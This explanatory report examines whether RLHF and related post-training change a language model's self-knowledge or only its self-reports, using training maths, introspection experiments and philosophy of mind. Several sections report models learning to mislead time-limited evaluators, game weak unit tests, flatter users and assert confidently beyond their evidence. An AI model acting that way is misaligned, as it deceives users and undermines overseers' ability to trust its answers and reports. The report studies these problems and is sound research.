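# How reinforcement learning from human feedback may change a language model's self-knowledge, and how to tell that from a change in behaviour

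## How chat models are trained, and what they might know about themselves

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which answers are better. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is now one of several stages in training a chat assistant. It changes how a model answers questions about the world and about itself, including how sure it is, whether it has feelings, and why it gave a particular answer.

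A self-report is anything a model says about its own knowledge, states, habits or reasons. When self-reports change after training, there are two broad explanations. The training may have changed the model's self-knowledge, meaning the information about itself that it has and can use, or it may have changed only what the model is disposed to say. If an assistant starts to answer "I don't know" more often, the same words could mean that it has become better at telling which questions it can answer, or that it has learned that raters like modesty.

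### From text predictor to assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers feed it an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text where an assistant would answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, fragments of a news chronicle and some remarks about the calendar.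 A base model can write sentences that begin with "I", but the "I" refers to whatever character the surrounding text suggests.

All training after pretraining is called post-training, and a saved copy of the model at any stage is called a checkpoint. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on example conversations. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only the assistant's words count towards the loss. Special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. During SFT, the model begins to learn the assistant persona, the character it will speak as, and it can pick up ready-made self-descriptions from the examples. In Lambert's illustration of one conversation format, the user asks "How are you doing?" and the assistant replies that it is a computer program and has no feelings. A model trained on such replies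 will produce similar ones whether or not it has inspected itself.

The examples often come from other models. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the reasoning version of Olmo 3 trained at this stage on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If one of those solutions includes "I'm not sure about this step", it expresses the teacher's uncertainty rather than Olmo 3's.

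RLHF proper needs a reward model. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then fit a model that gives each answer a single score, r. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers A; if A scores 2 points higher, the chance is about 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the recorded choices. This depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect, and a score is not an absolute measure of quality or truth. The reward model's input is the prompt and the answer, and doesn't include the internal computation of the model that wrote the answer.

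Next comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier. The quantity it tries to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities over answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and with enough optimisation the trained model will find answers that the reward model scores too highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard procedure in 2022. Lambert reports that it used roughly 10,000 demonstrations for fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement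 learning.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works towards the same objective without a separate reward model. It exploits the fact that the objective has an exact solution, the starting model's probabilities reweighted by reward, and reads the relation backwards: if the best model follows from the reward, then the reward can be written in terms of the model. The loss for one pair of answers is

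−log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

Here π is the probability of an answer under the model in training and π₀ its probability under the starting model. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model doesn't generate any text during training. Lambert points out that the loss can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. Nobody knows exactly where the freed probability goes.

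Many developers also use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program replaces the reward model. The program compares the final number in a maths solution with the known result, or runs the model's code against unit tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In its plain form, this reward does not depend on tone or on anything the model says about its own confidence.

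Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes a model. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training only selects a format. Lambert rejects this hypothesis. He is more sympathetic to the view that post-training draws out abilities already latent in the base model, but he expects that to hold only for light post-training, since reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of the computation. If post-training only draws out existing abilities, an assistant's accurate self-reports must rest on something the base model already had.

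### Which of this is RLHF

Strictly, RLHF means fitting a reward model to human preferences and then training the language model against it with reinforcement learning. DPO is closely related, and this report uses "preference training" for claims that hold for both. Neither term covers reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model whose developers chose that method over RLHF, explains that there is no reward model to train because every training prompt has a programmatic correctness check.

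The preference labels can also come from a language model instead of people, which *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) calls reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lambert reports that most popular datasets for DPO-style training are now synthetic in this way. For Olmo 3, the developers took chosen answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the model being trained learns from the contrast between them. They also trained the conversational version on pairs judged by a GPT model.

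This matters because much of the best evidence comes from such models. Their developers publish a checkpoint after each stage, so researchers can see when a property appears or disappears. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions, but can trace the change step by step in only the three whose developers released intermediate checkpoints. The DPO stage of Olmo 3 teaches the model from contrasts between other models' answers, so applying a result from that stage to RLHF with human raters requires further argument. In RLHF, the model's own answers are rewarded, so the training signal can depend on that model's particular mistakes in a way that a fixed set of Qwen answers cannot.

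The order of stages also varies. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The Swiss model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) went through reinforcement learning before DPO, with one more alignment stage at the end. Comparing the checkpoints before and after a stage isolates what that stage adds to all the earlier training, so "the effect of DPO" means something slightly different in the two families.

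The names of training stages can mislead. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the late pretraining of Olmo 3, so its base model has already been trained on assistant-style text. Its last training stage covers general chat as well as checkable tasks, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* lists that stage as having no KL penalty. The problem is worse for commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their developers run many rounds of training and don't publish the full details. An outsider who finds a change in these assistants' self-reports therefore can't attribute it to RLHF.

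### Looking inside

Questions about a model's self-knowledge eventually become questions about what happens inside the network. As a model processes text, each token passes through a series of layers (62 in Google's Gemma 3 27B). The numbers these layers compute are called activations. They are the closest thing a model has to a current state of mind, because they differ with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

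A language model's layers pass much of their information to one another through the residual stream. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. The final vector determines the probabilities for the next token. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers in this vector. Researchers commonly find one by averaging the model's activations on texts about a topic, such as bread, and subtracting the average for other texts. They can then measure how strongly the vector points in that direction at a given token, or add the direction to the vector, which shifts the model's output towards bread.

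A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether the statement being processed is true. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does with activation patching. They run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy the activations at a chosen layer and token from one run into the other, and check the output. If the output changes to match that of the run the activations came from, the model was relying on something at that layer and token.

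*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction when it sorts evidence about models into behavioural, representational and mechanistic. Research on board games provides the clearest examples of the last two. Researchers have decoded the state of the board from a model's activations, which is representational evidence, and have changed the model's moves by editing that internal board, which is mechanistic evidence. Self-reports would benefit from both kinds of test, because a report might match a state that a probe can read and still have no causal connection to it.

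### Six kinds of self-knowledge

Whether a model knows itself is too broad a question to test. A model could be good at one of the following and bad at another, and training could improve one while making another worse.

| Kind | A question to put to the model | What makes the answer true or false |
|---|---|---|
| What it knows and doesn't know | "Were you able to answer that question correctly?" | Whether its answers match the reference answer |
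| Its current internal states | "Do you detect an injected thought?" | Whether the experimenter altered its activations |
| Its behavioural tendencies | "Faced with this choice, would you take the short-term or the long-term option?" | What it does when it faces the choice |
| The causes of its answers | "Did the hint in the prompt affect your answer?" | Whether the answer changes without the hint |
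| Authorship | "Did you write this paragraph?" | The record of who generated the paragraph |
| Identity and situation | "Which company trained you, and is this a test?" | The developer's records and the experimenter's set-up |

Knowledge is the easiest to check, since thousands of quiz questions come with answer keys. Models answer with some randomness, so careful experimenters ask each question several times and use the share of correct answers. Asking the model for a percentage instead of a yes or no lets experimenters measure calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. *AwarenessBench* (2026) puts its yes-or-no question in a separate turn so that the reasoning behind the answer doesn't influence the self-assessment. But if the model can still see its earlier answer, it may just be marking it, as any competent outsider could.

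A model's reports about its internal states are harder to check because researchers normally have no independent record of those states. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) know the correct answer because they set the state themselves. They add a vector for a concept to the residual stream on some trials and not on others, tell the model that this may happen, and ask whether it has. For a state that arises by itself, such as uncertainty in the middle of a sentence, researchers need a probe to find the correct answer, and the probe's errors limit the test. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires that the report is accurate, that the model could not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, and that it registered the state internally before putting it into words. The last condition excludes cases where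 the model is merely pushed towards saying "love" and says it.

An experimenter can check what a model says about its own tendencies by running it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) describe a situation to a model, ask about its hypothetical response, and then put it in that situation in a separate conversation. They ask for a property of the response, such as its second character or whether it favours the long term, because a model asked for the response itself could simply answer as if the situation were real. The experimenter also has to rule out guessing, since a model that completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time can score 80% on "odd or even?" by always saying "even". A stricter test compares the model with a second model trained on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does,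 it has what Binder and colleagues call privileged access.

Testing what caused a model's answer requires a counterfactual. For a hint in the prompt, the experimenter runs the prompt many times with and without the hint and compares how often each answer appears, since a single changed answer could be chance. This shows whether the hint mattered, but not how it affected the answer. Similarly, finding out how a model added two numbers requires examining the computation itself, using patching or a similar method.

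*Know Thyself?* (2025) separates recognising one's own output from claiming an identity. Recognition is checked against a log of which model produced which text, and passages by other models and by people are mixed in so that a habit of answering "yes" doesn't improve the score. Because training produces successive checkpoints, an experimenter has to decide in advance whether a paragraph written by the SFT checkpoint counts as "yours" when the DPO checkpoint is asked.

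Identity looks simple, but it is the most misleading of the six. Binder and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o stating that it is GPT-4o from OpenAI. The statement is true, but the model very likely got it from its fine-tuning data or its prompt, and could make it without consulting its own states. To find out where such an answer comes from, a researcher can remove the identifying details from the prompt and search the training data for the claim, though the search is possible only where the developers have released the data, as with Olmo 3. Whether the current conversation is a test is a different sort of fact, because the experimenter knows the answer but no training document contains it. Even so, a model can often infer the answer from the wording of the prompt, as an attentive human reader could.

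## Governing one's own beliefs and behaving as trained

Behavioural alignment is the degree to which a language model's outputs are those its trainers want. "Epistemic self-government" has no settled technical use, but here it means a model's monitoring of its own states, together with the control that this monitoring has over what the model asserts and does. A model can give exactly the answers its trainers want while having no usable information about itself. Another model can have plenty of such information without it ever affecting what the model writes.

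### Monitoring and control

The two halves of that definition come from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, describe a student preparing for an exam as a system with two levels. The object level does the learning and remembering, while the meta-level holds a running model of how that is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back, which starts, continues or ends an activity.

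Monitoring can exist without control. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. Control can also rely on inaccurate monitoring. In one experiment they report, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would get everything right in a test, and they then recalled 49%. On Nelson and Narens's account, people stopped studying an item when they judged that they had learned it, so their monitoring controlled their studying even though it was badly wrong.

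Nelson and Narens report that people's judgments about their own memory are also not highly correlated with one another. These include judgments of how hard something will be to learn, whether they will still recall it next week, and whether they know a name that won't come to mind. This is a reason to expect different kinds of self-knowledge to be only loosely related in language models too.

In a model, the object level is the computation that produces an answer. Monitoring is any information in the activations that varies with the reliability of that computation and that the rest of the network can use. Control is the effect of this information on whether the model hedges, declines to answer or looks something up. None of this requires a separate module or conscious experience.

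The closest established usage is in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026). The paper defines metacognition in a generative system as the processes by which the system uses information about its own states and outputs to manage what it generates next. A confidence signal counts only if it is available for later evaluation or control, which rules out the spy. But the paper extends self-governance to users, software tools and institutions, so a system could achieve it because a separate program catches its mistakes. Studying what RLHF does to a model requires the narrower notion, which covers only what the model does unaided.

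### Knowing one's limits

In *Knowing Your Own Strength*, Anderson and Lux (2004) argue that self-government requires a person to understand how far she has the abilities her plans call for. Philosophers of autonomy had concentrated on whether she can judge which of her impulses and values are worth acting on, which Anderson and Lux treat as only part of what is required. They draw on cases of frontal brain injury, in which patients can lose the understanding of their own abilities. For example, a bookkeeper who returns to work after such an injury might be unable to tell that she no longer follows a column of figures. Her goals may be entirely her own, but she is poorly placed to carry them out or to ask for help.

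In *The Right Not to Know*, Chadwick (2004) replies that the requirement of accurate self-assessment is helpful in psychiatry but less valuable for an account of autonomy in general. Anderson and Lux restate their claim in *Accurate Self-Assessment, Autonomous Ignorance, and the Appreciation of Disability* (2004): a person's autonomy suffers when she is unable to appreciate whether she has the capacities for what she is undertaking. Under this wording, someone who could find out but prefers not to may still be autonomous. Similarly, a model that can detect that a question is beyond its ability, but has learned to answer anyway, has a different defect from one that can't detect this.

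### Observing a mind or making it up

Many philosophers have pictured self-knowledge as a kind of inward observation, as the word "monitoring" suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes inner-sense accounts, in which a scanning mechanism takes a mental state as input and produces a representation of it. The link between the state and its representation is causal and can fail, much as eyesight can.

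Richard Moran thinks the scanner is the wrong picture of how we know our own beliefs and intentions. If someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about geopolitics, not by searching your mind for a belief. On Moran's view, you may report your conclusion as your belief because it is up to you to settle what you believe by weighing reasons. McGeer retells his argument in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* with the example of a woman who has complete and perfectly accurate access to her own mind but no control over what comes and goes in it. Like the spy, she only observes her mind, as a telepath would observe someone else's.

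McGeer puts more weight on what happens after the report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with a person who says that she wants to go to the beach, and so commits herself to acting accordingly, for example by going when the chance arises. If her conduct doesn't match her words, she can retract the claim, explain herself or change what she does. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, compares this to chess, where a novice learns to regulate her own play under correction from other players, and so becomes intelligible to them.

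Critics of Moran and McGeer point out that knowledge normally depends on the thing known. You know where your dog is only if you would have believed something different had the dog been somewhere else. Being able to control a fact does not by itself make your beliefs sensitive to it in this way. Moran and McGeer have answers, but the objection is a good reason to keep both monitoring and control in the definition of self-government.

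The chess comparison is uncomfortably close to RLHF, in which outsiders also correct a learner's performance until it meets a shared standard. But McGeer's people hold one another to their words by watching what they do next, whereas a rater who compares two answers usually sees only the answers, and will reward "I always double-check my arithmetic" whether or not the model does. An assistant's statements in one conversation also don't change its weights, so a promise it makes there lasts only as long as the text that contains it.

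A true self-report can therefore come about in at least three ways. The state may cause the report, as in inner sense. The report may shape later conduct, as McGeer describes. Or training may have instilled the report and what it describes independently. Suppose developers use one set of examples to make a model give cautious financial advice and another to make it describe itself as cautious. The description is accurate, but if later training made the advice reckless, the model might still describe itself as cautious.

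### Four models that answer the same quiz

Four imaginary models can show how monitoring and good behaviour differ. Each answers 1,000 quiz questions and gets 700 right. The trainers know the error rate but can't check individual answers. They want a polite assistant that admits doubt in about three answers out of ten.

| | Outputs as the trainers want | Outputs not as the trainers want |
|---|---|---|
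| **Monitoring intact** | The self-monitor hedges on 270 of its 300 wrong answers and on 30 of its 700 right ones. | The silent tracker states all 1,000 answers with equal confidence. Offered the chance to swap some questions for others, it swaps mostly those it would have got wrong. |
| **Monitoring absent** | The polite hedger adds "I may be mistaken" to 300 answers picked at random. | The blusterer states all 1,000 answers with equal confidence, and swaps questions at random. |

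The self-monitor and the polite hedger each hedge 300 times, so a trainer who reads their transcripts without an answer key will like both. Someone who relies on the 700 answers each model didn't hedge will notice the difference. The self-monitor is right on 670 of them, or about 96%. The polite hedger hedges at random, on roughly 210 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so its unhedged answers are right about 70% of the time, the same as if it had never hedged.

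The silent tracker and the blusterer write indistinguishable answers. Only their responses to the offer to swap questions distinguish them, because the silent tracker has information about its own errors and can use it when deciding whether to swap. It has self-knowledge, and its monitoring controls some of what it does but not what it asserts.

Suppose we apply preference training to the two confident models. If the blusterer becomes the polite hedger, only its behaviour has changed. If the silent tracker becomes the self-monitor, its monitoring is unchanged but now controls what it says. In both cases an observer sees a model that never hedged start to hedge on 30% of its answers. Only a move from the bottom row to the top would add self-knowledge, and counting hedges can't reveal it.

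Real models fall between the cells, and the column a model belongs in depends on what its trainers prefer. If they preferred confidence in every answer, the silent tracker and the blusterer would both count as behaving well, even though neither had changed.

### Whether the distinction is empty

A sceptic can object that a self-report is itself behaviour. Training shapes it like any other text, and the evidence for "monitoring" is more text or choices such as swapping questions. On this view, there is no distinction between governing one's own beliefs and behaving as trained.

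The psychologists Nelson and Narens treat introspection as a kind of behaviour and compare it to a telescope. An optics researcher studies a telescope to find out what it shows correctly and where it distorts, whereas early astronomers assumed that it gave a true view. Nelson and Narens take the researcher's approach to self-reports, treating them as data to explain without assuming that they are accurate.

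But two models can give the same report of uncertainty when only one of the reports depends on what the model has learned. A model that hedges whenever a question sounds obscure will look much better than the polite hedger, because models have learned less about obscure things and so its hedges will often fall on wrong answers. If this model and the self-monitor are asked for the population of a small Moldovan village, both will answer that they aren't sure. If both are then trained on a document that gives the figure and asked again in the same words, the self-monitor should answer plainly, while the other model should go on hedging because the village still sounds obscure.

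The sceptic can point out that the second answer is also behaviour. But the claim that a model monitors itself is about how its behaviour would vary if its internal state changed while the prompt stayed fixed, and experimenters can test that by changing the state. If two models gave the same answers under every possible intervention, including interventions on their activations, there would be no difference left to argue about, but matching transcripts don't show that they would. It is hard in practice to change one thing at a time. Training on the document might also teach a model to sound confident about villages, so researchers prefer to intervene directly on activations where they can.

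Some researchers doubt that anything belongs in the top row of the table. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models complete patterns and have no beliefs. They describe generation as a random walk from token to token, in which true and false continuations are drawn from the same distribution, and argue that models have "forced confidence" where people have metacognition. The random walk is a fair description of how a model picks its next token, but it doesn't describe how the network computes the probabilities, and that computation could include an estimate of the model's own reliability. The argument is more relevant to whether models have beliefs in the human sense, which the table doesn't assume. Finding out whether they have usable information about their errors requires experiments.

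### What should count as introspection

Researchers who run such experiments disagree about what a model has to do to pass. In a 2025 paper, Comsa and Shanahan propose a lenient test, which counts a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. In their example, a model writes a short sentence and then says whether its temperature, the setting that determines how randomly it picks its next token, is high or low. If it answers correctly because a high temperature made the sentence odd, they count this as a minimal case of introspection. They don't count a model's account of how it composed a poem, because nothing shows that the account describes the actual process.

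Jack Lindsey's test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* is harder to pass because it requires grounding and internality as well as accuracy. A model's description of its state is grounded if it would have changed to match a different state, as in the village example. Internality means that the model did not infer the description from its own earlier output. This disqualifies the temperature guess, since the model works out its temperature from the sentence it wrote. It also disqualifies a model that an experimenter has steered into an obsession, if the model recognises the obsession by reading a few of its own sentences.

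Lindsey's last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register the state before reporting it. This is the hardest of the four to test, and the experiments approach it by asking the model whether it notices anything unusual. Injecting the concept of bread might push a model to say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would push the model to say "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that the work does not demonstrate the representations themselves. The criteria also cover only introspection that a model puts into words, so the silent tracker would fail them regardless of what went on inside it.

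Binder and colleagues define introspection as acquiring knowledge that originates in internal states and is neither contained in nor derived from the training data. They measure privileged access, which is how much better a model predicts its own behaviour than an outside predictor does. This requires no access to activations. It tests self-knowledge about what the model would do, whereas Lindsey tests self-knowledge about a state the model is in.

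In their 2025 reply to the light test, Song and co-authors also compare the model with an outsider. They require introspection to yield information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses no more computation. The temperature guess fails because anyone can read a strange sentence and infer a high temperature. In their own temperature experiments, they found models that appear to introspect by the light standard but don't by theirs.

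The stricter tests may hold models to a standard that people do not always meet. In a study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, shoppers said they had chosen between identical products by quality, although position on the table had apparently driven the choice. Their explanations would fail on accuracy alone. Gilbert Ryle thought that people learn about their own minds largely as they learn about other people's, partly by listening to their own speech and silent monologue. If he is right, many human self-reports would fail the test for internality even when they are accurate.

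The choice of test can reverse the conclusion about how training affected a model's self-knowledge. Suppose a model picks the long-term option in 60% of dilemmas before preference training and in 99% afterwards. After training, it can predict its own choices almost perfectly, but so can an outside observer. Its self-descriptions have become more accurate, while its advantage over the observer has almost disappeared. A test of accuracy would show that training had improved the model's self-knowledge, while a test of privileged access, which measures that advantage, would show a loss. Neither result would show whether the way the model monitors itself had changed.

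### The polite liar

The best-known criticism of RLHF is that it teaches models to sound sure. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, makes a philosophical version of this criticism. Raters prefer complete, fluent answers and mark down "I don't know". The reward model learns this preference, and reinforcement learning turns it into a habit of confident assertion. DeVilling argues that the resulting model is indifferent to truth because the reward depends on the impression an answer makes. Harry Frankfurt calls such speech bullshit, which differs from lying because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. DeVilling locates the indifference in the training objective and doesn't attribute intentions to the model.

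DeVilling's argument is most useful on calibration. He imagines a model that has an internal confidence of 70% on each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but it phrases every answer as "The answer is X". A user who trusts these answers will be wrong 30% of the time, with no warning about which ones to doubt. DeVilling proposes rewarding models for matching the force of an assertion to the evidence behind it, using the ratio of the two as a guide, but he admits that nobody yet has a good way to measure the evidence.

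The causal claim has much less support. DeVilling describes the paper as conceptual and its examples as illustrative. It contains no new measurements and doesn't compare any model before and after RLHF. A base model asked for a citation can also invent one, so an invented citation from an assistant can't show what RLHF contributed. The paper cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical answers to physicians' answers without independently checking their accuracy. The study doesn't isolate a preference for confidence, because the chatbot's answers also differed from the physicians' in other ways, such as empathy.

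DeVilling also overstates his case when he writes that truth "carries no gradient" in the reward. Raters catch some falsehoods, and when they do, true answers get more reward. He says raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, but "often" leaves the size of the effect unknown. The direction could also vary, since the same mechanism would produce a model that hedges politely if raters liked modesty.

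In one of DeVilling's transcripts, a commercial model with no access to a clock states that it is 3:47 PM in Tokyo. The user asks whether it is sure and points out that it has no real-time access, and the model apologises and agrees. DeVilling reads this as honesty that needed prompting. But the user supplied the fact that the model then admitted. The transcript therefore can't show whether the model knew its limits all along or had only learned to agree with people who correct it, since either would produce that reply.

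## What the training objective can and cannot change

DeVilling claims that models learn to assert things confidently because raters prefer confident answers. Whether this habit would hide the model's uncertainty or destroy it depends partly on the training objective. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, and it has an exact solution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the solution has the same form for RLHF and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which differ only in the source of the reward.

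### The exact solution

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Training looks for the new probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

while still adding up to 1. Moving a little probability onto an answer gains that answer's reward, but the penalty grows as the answer's probability rises above its starting value. At the optimum, shifting probability from one answer to another brings no further gain. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, works through the calculus. With a multiplier λ for the constraint that probabilities add up to 1, the condition for every answer is

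r(y) − β(log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

and rearranging it gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is strictly concave, so it has only one optimum.

Z drops out when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β)

Only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt matters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the optimum unchanged. For example, if raters gave the same low mark to every answer to questions about a model's feelings, those marks would not affect how the trained model answers such questions.

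*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The parameter β sets how much the evidence counts. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as β goes to zero, the model gives only the highest-scoring of the answers the starting model could have produced. Korbak and colleagues point out that maximising reward alone has this result even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly.

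### A bonus for confidence

Suppose a model hedges 70% of the time on each question it finds hard and 20% of the time on each question it finds easy. Raters like confidence, so the reward is 1 point higher for a confidently worded answer, whatever the question. If β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of confident wording by exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.4.

On hard questions, training raises the odds of a confident answer from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 3.17, so the model hedges 24% of the time instead of 70%. On easy questions, the odds rise from 4 to 29.6, and hedging falls from 20% to 3.3%.

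After training, the model hedges much less often, but it distinguishes hard questions from easy ones as well as before. Before training, its odds of hedging were 2.33 on hard questions and 0.25 on easy ones, a ratio of 9.3. Training divided both odds by 7.4, so the ratio did not change.

Users would still be worse off. If half of their questions are hard for the model, the share of its unhedged answers that are to hard questions rises from 27% before training to 44% afterwards. Hedges are now rare, but they are a better warning, since 88% of them fall on hard questions, up from 78%.

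A smaller β strengthens the effect. At β = 0.1, the same bonus multiplies the odds of confidence by more than 22,000, so the model hedges on about one hard question in 9,400 and one easy question in 88,000. The ratio is still 9.3, but nobody would find it by reading transcripts. Repeated training has a similar effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds against the same reward, each starting from the previous round's model, have the same theoretical optimum as one round with β divided by k. After two rounds at β = 0.5, the model in the example would hedge on only 4% of hard questions.

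### When the bonus depends on what raters can catch

The ratio did not change because the bonus was the same for every question. Now suppose that raters can check the answers to easy questions but not to hard ones, so they judge those by tone. Confident wording then gets a bonus only on hard questions. If the bonus is b(hard) on hard questions and b(easy) on easy ones, training multiplies the ratio by exp([b(easy) − b(hard)]/β).

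| Bonus for confident wording (β = 0.5) | Hedging on hard questions | Hedging on easy questions | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70% | 20% | 9.3 |
| 1 on every question | 24% | 3.3% | 9.3 |
| 1 on hard questions, 0 on easy ones | 24% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 1.5 on hard questions, 0 on easy ones | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| −1 on hard questions, 0 on easy ones | 95% | 20% | 69 |

With a bonus of 1 on hard questions only, the model hedges almost equally often on easy and hard questions, so its hedging reveals very little about what it finds hard. A bonus of 1.12 would remove the difference, and anything larger would make the model hedge more on easy questions than on hard ones. In the last row, raters can catch errors on hard questions and mark down confident mistakes, and training on their judgements increases the difference in hedging between hard and easy questions.

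Raters could also be able to check a model's answers to some hard questions but not others. The model would then hedge on 95% of the questions they can check and 24% of the rest, although it was equally unsure about both. Its hedging would be a better guide to what raters can check than to what the model knows.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a rule for any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't. The paper uses it to study agreement with users' false beliefs, but it applies equally to confident wording. In this report's notation, training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by the average of exp(r/β) over answers that show it, divided by the same average over answers that don't. Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high scores can dominate an average. Suppose every hedged answer scores 1, while 95% of confident answers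 score 0.5 and the other 5% score 3. Hedged answers have the higher average score, 1 compared with 0.625. Yet at β = 0.5 the odds of a confident answer roughly triple, because the optimum shifts so much probability to the few confident answers that score 3. A survey showing that raters prefer hedged answers on average therefore wouldn't establish whether training will make hedging more or less common.

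Experimental evidence supports the idea that the reward depends on what raters can catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used full RLHF to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to pick one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. They approved more answers after training, although the model was barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' approval of the wrong answer rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

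Wen and colleagues also trained a coding model with a reward for passing the two simplest unit tests, which imitated the light checks that people ran. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were still partly wrong. Wen and colleagues didn't measure hedging in either experiment, so the table remains a prediction. Automatic checkers have the same weakness when they accept some wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the reward can then rise while correctness falls, and that what developers observe during training is in general not enough to detect the accepted errors. They propose adding separate audits of correctness.

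### Many networks, one optimum

The optimum assigns a probability to every answer, but it doesn't specify how the network computes them. A network that estimates its own reliability and one that only recognises obscure topics could both hedge 24% of the time on hard questions. If their answer probabilities match, they receive the same average reward and incur the same KL penalty, so the objective scores them equally.

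If a model still hedges more on hard questions than on easy ones after training, something inside it must distinguish the two, even if that is only sensitivity to obscure words. If the difference in hedging disappears, the model may still distinguish them internally without showing it in its answers, so we can't conclude anything about its internals from the change.

Actual training also differs from the ideal. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and a real network may approximate it badly. The derivation treats each prompt independently, but a network uses one set of weights for all prompts, so rewards for travel advice could change how it talks about its feelings. Developers compute both the reward and the KL penalty on training prompts. If those prompts include no questions about the model itself, the objective doesn't directly constrain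 its self-reports. The formula doesn't apply to a stage without a KL penalty, such as the last stage of Olmo 3.

### True reports and expected reports

The reward model's only input is text, so it gives "I'm not certain about this" the same score whether the remark came from an internal state of uncertainty or from a habit of modesty.

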